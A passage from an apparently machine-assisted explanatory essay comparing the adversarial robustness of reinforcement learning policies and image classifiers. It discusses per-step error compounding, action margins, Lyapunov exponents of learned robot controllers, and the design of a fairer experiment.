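$$0.99^{200}\approx0.13.$$

To survive 90 per cent of episodes, a policy would need an error rate of about 0.05 per cent per step. On this calculation, a policy could be far more reliable than a classifier in each decision and still fail in most episodes.

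But most errors aren't fatal. If only one step in ten is dangerous, the same error rate gives a survival probability of $0.999^{200}\approx0.82$. In Pong, perturbing every tenth frame did little harm, because the agent could use the clean frames in between to correct its position, which a classifier labeling a single image can't do.

An attacker can undo much of this advantage by choosing when to attack. Suppose the policy's decisions are as hard to flip as the classifier's, so each attack succeeds only 15 per cent of the time, the rate that Sun and colleagues measured for the classifier. If an episode has 20 dangerous steps, the policy survives with a probability of $0.85^{20}$, or about 4 per cent. With five dangerous steps, it would survive 44 per cent of the time.

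If the Q-values are accurate, the margin between the two best actions is also the expected return lost by taking the second-best action once. With a margin of 0.04 per step and a discount of 0.99, taking the second-best action forever would lose $0.04/(1-0.99)=4$, or about a quarter of the average state value of 15 in Seaquest. This assumes that the margin stays the same along the new path, which an attacker would try to prevent. Small margins make decisions easier to flip, but many of these flips do little harm, so a high success rate in flipping actions can exaggerate the damage.

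### Tiny changes that grow

Feedback doesn't always correct an error. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a very small change in a simulated robot's state develops over time. They used the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average rate at which two nearly identical starting states move apart:

$$\lVert e_t\rVert\approx\lVert e_0\rVert\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

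Here $e_0$ is the initial difference and $e_t$ is the difference after $t$ steps. A negative exponent means the two paths converge, and a positive one means they separate exponentially until the robot's limited range of movement prevents further separation.

Young and Pugeault trained agents on seven tasks with three methods: SAC and TD3, which are actor-critic methods, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. They trained three agents separately for each combination of task and method, then changed the state by $10^{-4}$ and followed it for 1,000 steps. Under SAC and TD3, the changes died out in the three simple tasks, which involved moving a point or balancing a pole. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the changes grew under all three methods. When the robots took no actions, the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small changes grow or shrink, was zero.

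For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, the exponent was 0.161. At that rate, a difference doubles about every four steps and grows from $10^{-4}$ to 1 in about 57 steps. On the cheetah, where the exponent was 0.034, the same growth takes about 270 steps. In one example, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps and large differences in total reward.

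An agent can perform well even when its paths diverge. For example, two walkers can sway at different times without either falling. Dreamer V3 had its highest exponent, 0.169, on the task of standing upright, where it averaged 973 out of 1,000 points. The comparison with a passive robot also doesn't show that learned policies are unusually unstable, since a hand-designed walking controller might have a positive exponent too.

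The experiment changed the true state, whereas an observation attack leaves it intact. For small changes, the difference can be written as

$$e_{t+1}\approx(A+BK)\,e_t+BK\,\delta_t ,$$

where $e_t$ is now the deviation from the path without an attack. $A$ describes how a deviation carries over to the next step if the action stays the same, $K$ how strongly the policy's action reacts to its observation, and $B$ how the action affects the next state. Young and Pugeault set $e_0$ to a small value and kept $\delta_t$ at zero, so the policy always saw the truth. A single false observation starts from $e_0=0$ and leaves a deviation of $BK\delta_0$ one step later. From then on it grows or shrinks just like a change of state.

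The exponent therefore describes what happens after a false observation changes the action, but not how easily a false observation can change it. In Pong, a small perturbation often leaves the action unchanged, so it may have no later effect. An attacker who perturbs the observation at every step can also keep pushing the deviation in a harmful direction, even in a system that would otherwise correct itself.

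Young and Pugeault's attempt to reduce the exponents shows that they are only loosely linked to robustness against observation noise. During training, they had Dreamer V3 predict three possible futures and penalised it when these differed. This lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks. When they added random noise to every observation in six tasks, the penalty improved the return in four, including one where the exponent had risen. In the standing task, where the exponent had fallen most, from 0.169 to 0.065, the return under noise was about the same with the penalty as without it.

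### A fairer comparison

Future tests could separate these effects by training two networks with the same architecture on the same Pong screens. One would be an ordinary DQN, and the other would learn by cross-entropy to predict the DQN's actions, as a classifier learns labels. The two would share their inputs and their task, so a difference in how easily perturbations change their chosen actions would point to the training objective as the cause.

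The test should also use the same range of perturbation budgets and equally strong attacks for both networks. These attacks should include transferred perturbations and gradient-free searches, in case one network masks its gradients. Because raw scores have no common scale, the test should measure each network's margin as the smallest input change that flips its decision. Comparing only decisions with equal score gaps, relative to the score scale, would then show whether anything besides the gap makes policies fragile. This matching would also remove the effect of the gap itself, so the test should report results with and without it.

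Comparing policies with classifiers also requires a common measure of harm. Counting changed actions gives a harmless move in Pong the same weight as one that misses the ball. Comparing a policy's lost return with a classifier's lost accuracy mixes how easily single decisions change with how much the errors matter. A better test would report how often an attack changes each network's output, how much each changed action reduces the agent's return, and how much return the agent loses over a whole episode.

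Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that the usual small DQN agents on Atari change their decisions at smaller perturbation budgets than small CIFAR-10 classifiers do. Narrow margins are a likely reason, but the larger input may contribute. Actor-critic agents vary widely, which is a reason not to extend the claim to all policies.

The evidence is stronger for the claim that a policy's errors can be more harmful than a classifier's, at least in tasks where a robot can fall or a car can crash. Some of this harm doesn't depend on neural networks, since an exactly computed gridworld policy also moved into traps when it was given false positions. In tasks where the agent can recover, a single flipped action may do less harm than a wrong label.
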